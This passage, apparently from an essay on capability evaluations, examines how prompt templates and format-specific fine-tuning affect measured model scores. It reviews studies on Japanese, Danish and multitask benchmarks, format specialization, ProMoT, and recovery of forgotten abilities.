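The number 400 looks arbitrary. It stops being arbitrary if the curve is a slice, at y = −20, through the surface

f(x, y) = cos(√(x² + y²)),

a circular ripple like the one a stone makes in a pond. The surface has a simpler formula than the slice, which is a reason to believe in it. A mirror image of the ripple on the other side of the line would fit the slice just as well, so something other than the data may have to settle the choice.

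A lazy method that also always works to some extent is to assume the new dimension makes no difference and set f(x, y) = f(x). Ord suspects this may be the best available answer unless the full function is simpler than the slice f(x).

This may explain Chapman's results. Translating a tweet into French does not change its sentiment, so a model that ignores the new dimension still passes the French test if it can read French. The same model would get every label wrong when the instruction is reversed. Passing the French test is therefore weaker evidence that a model has learned the general rule, and it is less surprising that all four encodings passed.

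The tweets leave open how a model should treat French, since someone could intend the labels for English text only. GPT-4o mini applies the rule to French because its original training already linked the two languages. Chapman thinks the format matters for the same reason. Earlier training makes some continuations of a pattern much more natural than others, and "Positive" connects to more of that training than "Horizontal" does.

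### Choosing examples by their gradients

If some datasets point to the general rule better than others, an evaluator would want a way to search for them. Chapman proposes one based on gradients. The gradient for a training example is a list of numbers, one per parameter, which gives the direction in which changing the parameters would alter the loss fastest. For two examples with gradients g and h, the similarity

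cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

is 1 if they push the parameters the same way, 0 if the pushes are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

He suggests looking for examples of the wanted behaviour that differ in as many ways as possible but have similar gradients. Similar gradients would suggest that one process inside the model can solve them all. Variety would make it unlikely that this process is a narrow trick, because the trick would have to work for every wording, language and layout in the set. He presents this as an intuition about where to start looking, and says five months of work had not produced a working method.

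Parascandolo and colleagues had earlier built a related idea into the training procedure. They divide the data into settings, such as the two puzzle books, and update a parameter only if training on enough of the settings would move it in the same direction. With ten settings and a threshold of eight, a parameter that seven settings would raise and three would lower is left unchanged. This helped on an artificial task where several standard methods had failed. However, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods designed to generalize to new kinds of data and found that careful ordinary training matched the best of them.

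Later work gives some support to the premise that presentation changes what a model learns. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared two datasets with identical answers but different prompts, and found that their gradients were often unrelated or opposed. However, one set of prompts gave an educational reason for writing insecure code, so the prompts differed in meaning as well as wording. *TuneAhead* (2026) found that training runs with more consistent gradients tended to learn faster and end with higher accuracy. It also reports that mixing styles makes gradients less consistent, which is a difficulty for Chapman, who wants both variety and agreement.

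A more serious difficulty is that gradients respond to surface details that shouldn't affect the search. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) chose training examples by how well their gradients matched those of a small target set, then repeated the selection after changing only the wording of the target set's instructions. For HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the selections from a standard gradient method overlapped by an average of 23% for one model and 18% for another, measured as the number of shared examples divided by the number in either selection. Using only the gradients from one middle layer, together with a measure of similarity in meaning, raised the overlap to 49% and 37%. So a search like Chapman's might find examples that are only superficially similar, unless it first filters out the effect of wording.

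Similar gradients alone are not enough either. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) reports that picking the examples whose gradients best matched a desired change in the model gave worse results than picking at random, perhaps because the chosen examples were too similar to one another. Chapman's variety requirement is meant to prevent this.

### The cellular-automaton trial

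Chapman tried to generate a varied dataset using elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A cell's next value depends only on the current values of itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns the middle cell's next value, 0 or 1, for each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

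Rule 110 gives 0 for the patterns 111, 100 and 000, and 1 for the other five. Applied to the row 10010, it produces 10110 if the cells beyond the ends count as 0. If the row is a ring, so that the last cell is next to the first, it produces 10111. A model trained only on rows with ends has no examples of how to update a ring.

Such features are easy to hold fixed in training and vary afterwards, which makes automata convenient for studying hyperpolation. Chapman's procedure had five steps:

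1. Fine-tune a model to advance an automaton by one step.
2. Change something that was constant in training, such as the length of the row, the symbols for the cells, the language of the prompt or whether the row is a ring, and sample answers until one is correct.
3. Check that the answer derives the next row by coherent reasoning.
4. Add the answer to the training data and fine-tune a new model.
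5. Test whether this model does better than models trained on data from other methods when yet another feature changes.

Chapman called the results underwhelming and couldn't tell whether the method had failed or needed a larger scale. The procedure also selects examples by whether the model solved them, without comparing gradients, so it tests the value of variety more than the full proposal. He regretted not switching from OpenAI's service to a model with downloadable parameters, which would have let him compute gradients directly.

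This kind of model can learn the task. *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024) found that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can learn the rules and predict the next row, though they do worse at predicting several steps ahead without writing out the rows in between.

### What the experiment leaves open

The reversed instruction arguably changes the task, since someone who wants a sentiment classifier has no obvious reason to care whether it can also give wrong answers on request. Reversing labels may also be hard in itself. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that small models could not adopt swapped labels from examples in the prompt. But GPT-4o mini followed the reversed instruction after training on the two sensible encodings, so a general difficulty with reversal can't explain the difference between encodings.

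A simpler explanation is that the models didn't need the instruction during training, because it was the same in all 256 examples. Later methods remove this shortcut by changing what the labels mean during training. In *Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (2025), the prompt might define "neutral" as approval in one batch of examples and as criticism in the next, so a model needs the definition to answer correctly. With such training, models trained on the odd encodings might have passed the reversed test too. However, in *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026), training a classifier on varied label wording made it more accurate with unfamiliar ordinary words as labels, but not with abbreviations or arbitrary codes.

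Chapman raises two other objections himself. The first is that the models had to answer in one token, with no room to reason, and he expects that reasoning would have made the task much easier to teach. He replies that a good evaluation method should find the best performance possible under any constraint. The second, which he takes more seriously, is that his dataset was small and uniform, and a more diverse one might not have the same weakness even if it covered only a small part of the target. He doubts this but has no experiment to rule it out.

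He also concedes that format should matter little when there is enough good data to teach the general rule to a model with random parameters. A set of 256 tweets is far too small, since such a model could not even learn English from it. Evaluators of dangerous abilities rarely have enough data either, so their scores can still depend on the format.

Chapman had hoped to use this work to show that some past safety evaluation had underestimated a model. He reports that he had not managed to, and that he is thankful.

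## Training on one template and testing on many

Training a model on one template and evaluating it on several is a direct test of the re-prompting version of the bound. It fills in one row of the S(i, j) table.

### Letters and digits in Japanese tests

In *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance*, Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues (2024) trained four Japanese language models of about 7 billion parameters on only the first template for each test, then tested them on all of that test's templates. The tests included natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Each test had between 8 and 18 templates, which combined a wording with an answer format. For example, the answer to the same question might be a digit from 0 to 2 in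 one template and a letter in another.

On both tests, accuracy varied greatly depending on whether the template called for letters or numbers. The models also scored lower with some templates when rating the similarity of two sentences or judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

The scoring rules can produce such a drop without any loss of ability. Suppose a model has learned to write 0, 1 or 2, and the new template asks for A, B or C. If the model still writes "1", the scoring program finds no letter and assigns a default label. In the inference test the default is "entailment", which is right for about 14.5% of the items, so a model that judged every pair correctly but kept writing digits would score about 14.5%.

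The default can also inflate a model's score. In the grammar test the default is "acceptable", which is right for 83.9% of the sentences, so a model that wrote only gibberish would score almost as high as the best fine-tuned models, which reached about 86%. The paper also gives a correlation measure that reveals this problem, because it is zero for any model that labels every sentence the same way.

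Constrained decoding removes unreadable answers. Each template has a pattern describing its permitted answers, such as "one digit from 0 to 2". Before the model picks each token, a program rules out every token that would break the pattern. With this constraint, scores for some of the models varied less across templates. Sakai and colleagues conclude that the models could respond to the questions but did not reliably follow the required output format.

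The constraint only ensures that the answer has the right form. If a model has not worked out that B now means what 1 meant before, it will still answer with a letter, but the wrong one. The constraint can even lower a score. Another model, LLM-jp-13B, had 90.3% accuracy on the inference test when it could answer freely and 55.3% under the constraint. An evaluator who used only one method could badly misjudge a model, so it makes sense to try both and keep the higher score.

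The paper's main experiment suggests that the letter templates were not simply harder. In that experiment, the same four models trained on all the templates together and scored about 91% on the inference test and 90–93% on the everyday-knowledge questions. Their scores varied little between templates, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. So the models could learn to answer in either form, and the large differences appeared when they had trained on only one.

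The standard deviations follow from a measure that Sakai and colleagues propose, the Sharpe score:

Sharpe score = μ / (ασ + 1),

where μ is the mean score over the templates, σ is the standard deviation and α sets the penalty for variation, normally 1. (The published values do not all fit this formula. For LLM-jp-13B under the constraint they imply a standard deviation of 74 points on the inference test, and accuracies between 0 and 100% cannot vary that much. The figure of one point is therefore approximate.)

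A measure that rewards stability suits a company choosing a dependable product, but it is a poor guide to the most a model can do. For example, a model that scored 40% on nine templates and 90% on a tenth would have a mean of 45%, a standard deviation of 15 points and a Sharpe score of 0.39. A model that scored 45% on every template would rank higher, with a Sharpe score of 0.45, although the first model could do twice as well with the right template.

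Sakai and colleagues emphasize a loss on unfamiliar formats, which does not contradict the re-prompting version of the bound. But they trained on only one template, and training on another might give different results.

### A Danish prompt and ten alternatives

In a newer study, models often scored higher on formats they had not trained on. Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to detect offensive posts in Danish. The data came from Facebook and Reddit. For the balanced version of the task, the researchers took all 425 offensive posts and a random 425 of the others, and divided them in two ways:

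- the 80/10/10 split, with 680 posts for training, 85 for validation and 85 for testing;
- the 60/10/30 split, with 510 for training, 85 for validation and 255 for testing.

The researchers trained every model on the same short Danish prompt, which asks whether the text is hate speech and requests only "Ja" or "Nej" (yes or no). They then tested each model on this prompt and ten others. One offered labelled options, A and B, and a cloze prompt left a gap for the model to fill. Three others asked for an explanation after the verdict, the group a post targeted, and the speech act it performed (an "illocutionary" prompt, in the philosopher J. L. Austin's term). The "functional" prompt asked whether the post excluded people or asserted dominance over them. One prompt told the model to judge as the victim, and another as an expert moderator. The last two supplied a definition and a set of rules,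 respectively.

Some of these prompts change more than the layout. A prompt that includes a definition also gives the model information about the task, which can improve its performance. This matters here because the dataset labels any post with profanity as offensive, which is broader than hate speech.

The study measures performance by F1 for the offensive class. Precision P is the share of flagged posts that are really offensive, recall R is the share of offensive posts that the model flags, and

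F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

On a balanced test set, a model that flags every post has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is about 0.67, even though it can't tell posts apart and its accuracy is 50%. The table gives F1 scores along with accuracies calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model and split | F1 on the training prompt | Highest F1 on another prompt | Accuracy on the two prompts |
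|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 80/10/10 | 0.64 | 0.79 (target group) | 69%, 78% |
| Mistral, 80/10/10 | 0.65 | 0.66 (illocutionary; rules) | 55%, 49% |
| Gemma, 80/10/10 | 0.84 | 0.77 (labelled options) | 84%, 78% |
| Qwen, 80/10/10 | 0.73 | 0.80 (verdict, then explanation) | 67%, 79% |
| LLaMA, 60/10/30 | 0.67 | 0.82 (expert moderator) | 50%, 80% |
| Mistral, 60/10/30 | 0.42 | 0.65 (functional) | 49%, 55% |
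| Gemma, 60/10/30 | 0.51 | 0.74 (illocutionary) | 52%, 67% |
| Qwen, 60/10/30 | 0.67 | 0.74 (expert moderator) | 50%, 68% |

In seven of the eight rows, another prompt beat the training prompt on F1. But Mistral's 0.66 in the smaller test comes from prompts under which it flagged all 85 posts, and its accuracy fell. Its rise from 0.42 to 0.65 in the larger test also comes mostly from flagging more posts. LLaMA's improvement is real, because it flagged nearly every post on its training prompt, but when prompted as an "expert moderator" it caught 93% of the offensive posts and was right about 74% of those it flagged.

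### The best of eleven on a small test set

If all eleven prompts were equally good, the training prompt would have only a 1 in 11 chance of scoring highest, so reporting the best of the eleven would usually show some improvement over it. Across eight rows, some other prompt would score highest about 7.3 times on average, and one did so 7 times. The count is therefore no evidence that models do best on the format they trained on, or that they do worse on it.

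The size of the improvement is more informative. A measured accuracy p on n items has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At p = 70%, the standard error is 5.0 points for 85 posts and 2.9 points for 255. If ten equally good prompts had independent errors, the highest of their scores would on average be about 1.54 standard errors too high, which is nearly 8 points on the smaller test set and more than 4 on the larger. All the prompts are tested on the same posts, so their errors are partly shared and the true inflation is probably smaller. The training prompt's own score is uncertain too.

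Luck in choosing the best prompt could therefore explain LLaMA's 9-point rise and Qwen's 12-point rise on the 85 posts, as well as Mistral's 6-point rise on the larger set. It is a poor explanation for rises of 15, 18 and 30 points on 255 posts, so the re-prompting version fails for Gemma, Qwen and LLaMA in the 60/10/30 split. An evaluator can avoid the inflation by choosing the prompt on one set of items and measuring the score on another.

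Adl Zarabi and colleagues did only one training run in each condition, so their results don't show whether another run would produce a similar gap. They also sampled every answer from the model's probabilities, and they warn against reading much into differences of a few points. One run is still enough for a counterexample to the re-prompting version, because that version is a claim about the particular model an evaluator has trained.

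In all three failures, however, the model scored at or barely above chance on its own training prompt. Gemma scored 84% on its training prompt after training on 680 posts, but only 52% after training on 510. That is a large drop for a quarter less data, so the smaller run may have gone badly. A careful evaluator who saw a model say yes to almost every post would probably retrain it. In the one case where training clearly worked, Gemma in the 80/10/10 split, none of the other ten prompts did better than the training prompt.

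But a score near chance would also reassure someone evaluating a model for a dangerous ability. Someone who had tested the fine-tuned LLaMA only on its training prompt could have concluded that it couldn't recognize offensive posts, even though the same model got 80% right with a different prompt.

Mistral's results bear on the prompt-only version. Without fine-tuning, it reached an F1 of 0.74 on its best prompt in the 60/10/30 split, which on a balanced test set requires an accuracy of at least 65%. The fine-tuned Mistral had 49% accuracy on its training prompt and did not reach an F1 of 0.74 on any prompt. Choosing the best of eleven prompts inflates the untuned score a little, but probably not enough to explain a gap of at least 16 percentage points in accuracy.

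### When an unreadable answer counts as "no"

Adl Zarabi and colleagues used a program to turn each output into a verdict. If the program found no verdict in the expected form, it counted the post as "not offensive", so a formatting error could be mistaken for a failure to recognize offensive language.

Let c be the share of outputs that the program can read, a the accuracy on those outputs, and d the accuracy of the default label. The measured accuracy is

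ca + (1 − c)d.

Suppose that a model judges 90% of posts correctly but only a quarter of its outputs are readable, and that whether an output is readable doesn't depend on the post. On a balanced test set, d, the accuracy on unreadable outputs, is 50%. The measured accuracy is then 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%, which understates how well the model can do the task.

If only 13% of posts are offensive, as in the full Danish dataset, the default is right 87% of the time and the measured accuracy rises to about 88%. Yet the model gets credit for catching only 22.5% of the offensive posts, because the scorer can't read three quarters of its correct "offensive" answers. The 60% and the 88% come from the same ability and the same rate of format compliance, so an evaluator needs to report c alongside the score.

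Something like this happened with Gemma before fine-tuning, when 96% of its outputs on the illocutionary prompt had no verdict in the expected form. It flagged seven of the 85 test posts, and six of those were offensive, giving a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.14. After fine-tuning on the yes/no prompt, it flagged 25 posts under the illocutionary prompt, 20 of them correctly. Precision hardly changed, at 0.80, and recall rose to 0.48. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from giving verdicts in the expected form, though seven flagged posts are too few to estimate the original model's precision reliably.

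Adl Zarabi and colleagues corrected for unreadable outputs by recalculating the scores from only the readable ones. Most of the models' average scores, which cover all the prompts and use F1 for both classes, changed by 0.02 or less. The largest change was 0.07, for the untuned Gemma. This correction works only if the readable outputs are typical of the rest, which they won't be if a model follows the format mainly on easy posts.

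The same recount found that only 26% of the fine-tuned LLaMA's outputs on balanced data were readable, which is hard to reconcile with the model's reported scores. If the scoring program had counted the other 74% as "not offensive", it could have flagged at most 26% of posts. But the precision and recall in the 60/10/30 split imply that the program flagged about 77% on average. Either it found verdicts in many outputs that the recount rejected, or the two figures cover different outputs.

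This makes the absolute scores less certain, but it does not easily explain the 0.82. Unreadable outputs that occur at random would lower the flag rate equally for offensive and harmless posts, so they could not help tell the two apart. Under the expert-moderator prompt, LLaMA's outputs led to flags on 93% of the offensive posts and about a third of the harmless ones, so they contained information about which posts were offensive.

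A model can also follow the format perfectly and still score below its ability because its threshold for answering "yes" is badly set. LLaMA answered "yes" to nearly every post, but it may still have given "yes" a higher probability on the offensive ones. Comparing those probabilities, instead of sampling one answer per post, would show whether it could distinguish the posts under its training prompt. If so, the expert-moderator prompt mainly shifted the threshold, and the evaluator could have found the ability without changing the format.

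### Each prompt as the training prompt

Adl Zarabi and colleagues also trained a separate copy of each model on each of the eleven prompts and tested it on the other ten. The results form a matrix with one row per training prompt, so the conclusions do not depend on a single choice of template.

Models trained on the labelled options or the cloze prompt showed almost no transfer to the other prompts. Training on prompts about the intent, impact or perspective behind a judgement transferred better, though the best training prompt varied by model. The researchers attribute the poor transfer to incompatible answer formats.

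On this explanation, a model can score near zero and still be able to recognize offensive posts. Suppose it was trained to write "A" for offensive and "B" for not offensive, and still does so when a new prompt asks for "Ja" or "Nej". If the program cannot parse either letter, it counts every post as not offensive. F1 for the offensive class is then zero, even if the model wrote the right letter every time.

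Two facts suggest this. The plain yes/no prompt is also mostly a request for a particular answer format, but it is not among the prompts that failed to transfer. Before any fine-tuning, 86% to 98% of the four models' outputs on the cloze prompt were unreadable, so filling a gap was an awkward way to answer from the start. The prompts about intent and perspective may share enough of their answer format with the yes/no prompt to avoid this problem, which would explain part of their advantage without any deeper understanding.

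The scoring program also misread about 9% of well-formed answers to the prompt with labelled options, and the researchers base their conclusions on the other ten prompts. A recount that accepted "A" as well as "Ja" would show how much of the failure to transfer was due to answer format. Constrained decoding, as used in the Japanese tests, would help to check this.

If a model scores 0.6 on its training prompt and close to zero on the other ten, the re-prompting version of the bound holds for that model's row of the matrix, but perhaps only because the model cannot give readable answers to those ten prompts. The two findings on transfer do not test the re-tuning version, which depends on the matrix's diagonal, where each model takes the test in the format it was trained on.

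### Larger training sets and new tasks

Both studies trained a model on a single task. Fine-tuning on many tasks, with one template for each, might make a model less dependent on any particular layout. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters this way on 48 datasets. They then tested them on 11 datasets from types of task not included in training, using every suitable template, at least five per dataset.

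Training raised the average score of the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, from 0.051 to 0.479 on Rouge-L, which measures how closely the output matches the expected text. Before training, the model mostly failed to follow the format. After training, its average score still ranged from 0.210 with the worst template for each dataset to 0.629 with the best. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model depended considerably less on the template. The experiment does not test the bound directly, because the test tasks were new as well as the templates, so there is no matched score to compare with. But it shows that a small model's score can still depend heavily on the format after fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of examples.

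A different prompt can also change whether a model refuses to answer. Ordinary fine-tuning, for example on school mathematics, can weaken a chat model's refusals. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) varied the training and test templates separately and measured unsafe behaviour. They found much less weakening when they trained the model without a safety prompt and added one only for the test. In an evaluation of a dangerous ability, a fine-tuned model's score may therefore fall on a new template because the model refuses, so evaluators also need to count refusals separately.

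Average scores can hide a further effect of the format. Imagine a test with two questions, where a model answers only the first correctly under template A and only the second under template B. Both templates score 50%, so the choice seems not to matter, yet it decides the result on every question. Sadrieh measures this by comparing two gaps. The global gap is the best template's average score minus the worst template's. The local gap takes the best score minus the worst on each question and then averages over the questions. The interaction fraction is

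ρ = 1 − (global gap / local gap).

It is 0 when the same templates are best and worst on every question, and 1 in the example above. Sadrieh reports an average of 54%, and more than 70% on some tasks. Much of the variation therefore depends on which template is paired with which question, and few templates are best or worst on every question.

This matters where a person can recognize a correct answer. Someone who wants working code can try several templates on each problem, run the results and keep whatever works. If two templates each solve 60% of the problems and their failures are independent, the user can solve 84% by trying both. The user could then exceed the bound even if every score S(i, j) in the row stays within it.

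The same calculation is misleading for yes/no questions. Sadrieh calls a question solvable if the model gets it right under at least one template. A model that guessed independently on each of ten templates would be right at least once on 99.9% of yes/no questions, but its guesses would not show which answer was correct.

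## Why fine-tuning can weaken a model on other formats

In the earlier invented scores, fine-tuning on format A lowered the model's score on format B from 68% to 41%. Real models can lose far more within a few hundred training steps. Much of the loss comes from the model adapting to the form of its training answers, and it often keeps the ability that produced its old answers.

### A model that answers "True" to a trivia question

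In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a Google model with 13 billion parameters, on 2,490 pairs of sentences from a test called RTE. The model had to write "True" if the first sentence implied the second and "False" if it did not. The researchers then gave it other tasks, each with a solved example in the prompt to show what sort of answer to write. The last column of the table is for a remedy explained below.

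| Test | Original model | Standard fine-tuning on RTE | Two-stage fine-tuning on RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, no example (% correct) | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| TriviaQA (% exact matches) | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| WebQuestions (% exact matches) | 9.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| English to German (overlap with a reference translation, 0–100) | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| XSum news summaries (overlap with a reference summary, 0–100) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
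| CB, another true/false/neither test (% correct) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |

After 300 steps of standard fine-tuning, the model wrote "True" or "False" in reply to 90% of the trivia questions. After 500 steps it did so for more than 99% of the requests for a German translation. Wang and colleagues call this format specialization. They use "format" to mean anything the training answers have in common, such as language, length or style.

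The scores fell to nearly zero on six of the eight tasks they tried. The two exceptions, CB and a test of word meanings, also called for answers such as "True" and "False". Training the model instead on OpenbookQA, a science test with answers from A to D, reduced those two scores to zero as well. The original model had no skill to lose on the word-meaning test, where its score of 49.7% was about what guessing would give, so a fall to exactly zero can only mean that it had stopped writing "True" or "False".

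After training on English–French translation, the model wrote French when asked for German. When asked where Harley-Davidson has its headquarters, it repeated the question, answered correctly ("Milwaukee, Wisconsin") and then kept writing questions and answers. Exact-match scoring gives such an output no credit.

### The model fits the format first

To find out when the specialization happens, Wang and colleagues made a second version of RTE with shuffled labels. Because these labels are unrelated to the sentence pairs, a model can learn from them only that the answer is "True" or "False", and roughly how often each occurs. Wang and colleagues treated the gradient on the shuffled data as the part of training that teaches format, and compared it with the gradient on the real data using the cosine measure described earlier.

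At the first step, training on the real labels pushed the parameters in almost the same direction as training on meaningless ones, with a cosine between the two directions close to 1. After 400 steps, the cosine had dropped to about 0.2. By then nearly every output was "True" or "False", and the model only had to learn which answer was correct for each sentence pair.

An evaluator therefore can't rely on ending fine-tuning early to avoid the damage, because the model may stop producing other forms of answer before it has learned much about the task.

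### A soft prompt that absorbs the format

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called ProMoT (prompt tuning with model tuning), which adds a soft prompt where the format can be stored instead of in the model's weights. A soft prompt is a short series of trainable vectors placed in front of the input. The model processes them like words, though they need not match any real word.

1. Freeze the model and train only a soft prompt of 100 vectors, for 5,000 steps. Because training fits the format first, the soft prompt should absorb most of it.
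2. Freeze the best soft prompt, leave it in place and train the model itself for 1,000 steps. The prompt already supplies the format, so the training has less reason to write it into the model's parameters.
3. When testing on the original kind of task, keep the soft prompt. For anything else, remove it.

The method preserved the trivia and summary scores without lowering the score on RTE. In translation, standard training on English–French lowered the English–German score from 4.0 to 0.8. The two-stage method, with a solved example added to each training prompt, raised it to 16.1, and raised the English–Romanian score from 1.8 to 17.6. The two methods' English–French scores were almost equal, at 41.8 and 41.2. Training on French evidently improved the model's translation in general, but its German and Romanian scores after standard fine-tuning did not show this.

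Training in two stages was essential. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together, the trivia score fell to 0.8%. It fell to the same level with a soft prompt of random vectors, and to almost zero with only a solved example in ordinary words. With both stages and the solved example, it stayed at 17.8%.

A soft prompt may absorb more than the format. mT5 is also an old model now, and the damage was smaller in PaLM 8B, whose design is closer to that of today's chat models. Training PaLM 8B on English–French translation lowered its trivia score only from 44.7% to 37.1%, although its English–German score fell from 23.9 to 3.8.

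ProMoT can also beat standard fine-tuning on the trained task. On OpenbookQA, it scored 81.6%, compared with 77.2% for standard fine-tuning on the same questions. Some of that gain may come from ProMoT's longer training, which took 6,000 steps in total rather than 1,000. Still, reporting 77.2% as the model's maximum would have understated it by more than four points.

### Three layouts for the same task

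In the mT5 tests, the task changed along with the format. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, kept the task fixed and changed only the layout. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, as well as OLMo-1B at several points in its original training, on four tasks: summarizing, writing questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and spotting paraphrases. For each task they used 6,000 examples and tested three layouts, always with four solved examples in the prompt:

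- the training layout, which labelled each part of the prompt with a word such as "Input" or "Summary";
- an instruction in ordinary English, such as a request to read a text and provide a summary;
- the bare input, with no labels or instruction.

The bare input gave the worst results for both models. The training layout and the instruction worked about equally well, except in the early versions of OLMo, which depended much more on the layout they had trained on. Sun and Dredze conclude that a model learns to follow instructions during its original training, and that fine-tuning on another layout does not remove this ability.

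On the two classification tasks, the scoring picked the most probable of the permitted labels, so it would have missed any damage that made a model write something else. The summaries and questions were free text, where such damage could show, but models did about as well with the instruction as with the training layout. The poor results with the bare input are weak evidence of damage, because that layout also gives the model less information about what to do.

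When the task also changed, the pattern seen in mT5 reappeared. After training on classification, OLMo scored on average 61.4% lower on the writing tasks than it had before training. Training on writing left its classification scores almost unchanged, but those were already at about chance level, so they had little room to fall.

Other models have kept their gains when the prompt was reworded. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), 12 models learned from a single template to draw random numbers from a stated distribution. Each fine-tuned model did better on its worst wording than the original model did on its best. The most trouble came when the smallest Qwen models were given the distribution as a JSON object. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), small models trained on one wording of a film-review task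 also stayed accurate on two others. The risk of specializing to a template therefore varies with the model and the task, and it seems highest when the new format needs a different kind of answer.

### Hidden or erased?

When a score falls after fine-tuning, the model may have lost the ability, or it may still have it but not use it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) for the finding that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. The idea of implicit inference is that a model infers from the prompt which task to do, and fine-tuning makes it too likely to choose the training task. A prompt unlike the training examples makes the model less likely to choose that task by mistake, and the older behaviour returns.

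Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model a quick method that is right 60% of the time, but the model could already use a slower method that is right 80% of the time. If the model uses the quick method in 95% of cases on the training format, it scores 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 80% = 61%. If it uses the quick method in 20% of cases on an unfamiliar format, it scores 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 80% = 76% there.

This would clearly break the re-prompting version of the bound. The parameters are the same in both tests, so the better method was already in the model when the evaluator measured 61%, and an outsider could reach it without any training. Recovering just any lost ability would not break the bound, however. The bound concerns the trained task, while research on forgetting mostly concerns abilities that the training did not target. The bound fails in this way only if the training replaced a good method for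 the task with a worse one, which could happen when the training examples contain short answers and the model would otherwise have reasoned at length.

Palit and colleagues looked for hidden abilities in a model's parameters. They collected facts that OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, could state correctly, then fine-tuned it on new facts with different answers. One run used new facts about invented people, and another used new facts about real products. Recall of the old facts dropped in both runs. In the run with invented people, recall recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though the training included none of the old ones, and then slowly declined. Recall never recovered in the run with real products.

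Fine-tuning changes each matrix of parameters W by some amount ΔW, which one can write as a sum of simple terms:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each term moves the model's internal states along one direction u, and the first term is the largest. Palit and colleagues subtracted the first term from every matrix. This restored most of the old facts in both runs, including those the model had seemed to be gradually losing. Subtracting a random term of the same size had no effect.

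Their explanation is that the new facts all push the model towards the same new set of answers. This shifts every stored fact in the same direction, so the model gives the new answers instead of the old ones, but the differences between the old facts remain. This resembles the way mT5 came to answer everything with "True" or "False", though the experiment tested facts rather than templates and used only one pretrained model. In smaller models the researchers trained themselves, a higher learning rate made the collapse worse. An evaluator who raises the learning rate to get a stronger result on one format may therefore weaken the model more on the others.

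Some of what was lost did not come back. Alongside the shared push, Palit and colleagues found a slower change that affects each fact separately and erases it. A test score alone can't show which of the two caused a drop. For example, *Learning from the Undesirable* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LIMA, a small set of general instructions and answers, lowered its average on three maths tests from 60.5 to 52.4, while its average on four knowledge tests hardly changed, from 74.0 to 73.7. The maths skill may have been damaged, or a different prompt might have brought it back.

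### Training on many templates

If training on a single format causes the specialization, more variety in the training data should reduce it. Wang and colleagues found that standard training on RTE and English–French translation together left the trivia score at 15.8%, compared with about 3% or less after training on either task alone. But the combined training still lowered the summary score from 6.4 to 0.4.

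Varying the template within a task has given mixed results. The Japanese models described earlier varied little between templates after training on all of them. Seleznyov and colleagues found much less of this benefit when they trained eight open models on examples in many formats. The trained models were much more accurate than the original models given two solved examples in the prompt. But the spread in accuracy between formats clearly shrank for only one model, grew for another and did not clearly change for the other six. They did not compare this with training on a single format, which might have made the spread larger.

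Batch calibration, which requires no training, improved stability more. It measures how strongly a model favours each answer on average over a batch of questions, then subtracts that preference before choosing an answer. It reduced the spread in scores across formats for six of the eight models, which suggests that much of the spread came from formats biasing the model towards particular labels. It works badly when one answer is correct far more often than the others.

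Sadrieh and Štefánik also tried several ways of mixing templates, and using only one template in each training batch was the most reliable. This raised the average score under the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363 for the smallest Llama model and from 0.308 to 0.449 for the smallest Qwen model. More training on single templates did not produce the same gain. Yet under every method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40–57% of performance, and several methods lowered the worst-template score of Llama 3.1 8B.

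Templates also interfere with each other during training. When Sadrieh and Štefánik computed a separate gradient for each template, the gradients had opposite signs on 57–64% of the parameters. Putting all the templates for an example into one batch averages these gradients, so part of the learning cancels out. In his thesis, Sadrieh tries to prevent this by dropping very small gradient values, then averaging only those whose sign matches the majority. If three templates would change a parameter by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3, the ordinary average is +0.1, while the average of the two that agree is +0.3. When training adjusted all of a model's parameters, this method nearly halved the variation between templates on individual questions, with little loss of accuracy.

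An evaluator needs to be careful with these remedies, because they are mostly meant to improve consistency. Putting all the templates into one batch narrowed the spread, but mainly by lowering the score on the best template, which is the one that matters for an upper bound. Fine-tuning may not be the best way to get a high score. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.660 without fine-tuning, when it had four solved examples in the prompt, compared with 0.634 after training on single templates and 0.673 at best after training on many.

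### What a low score on another format means

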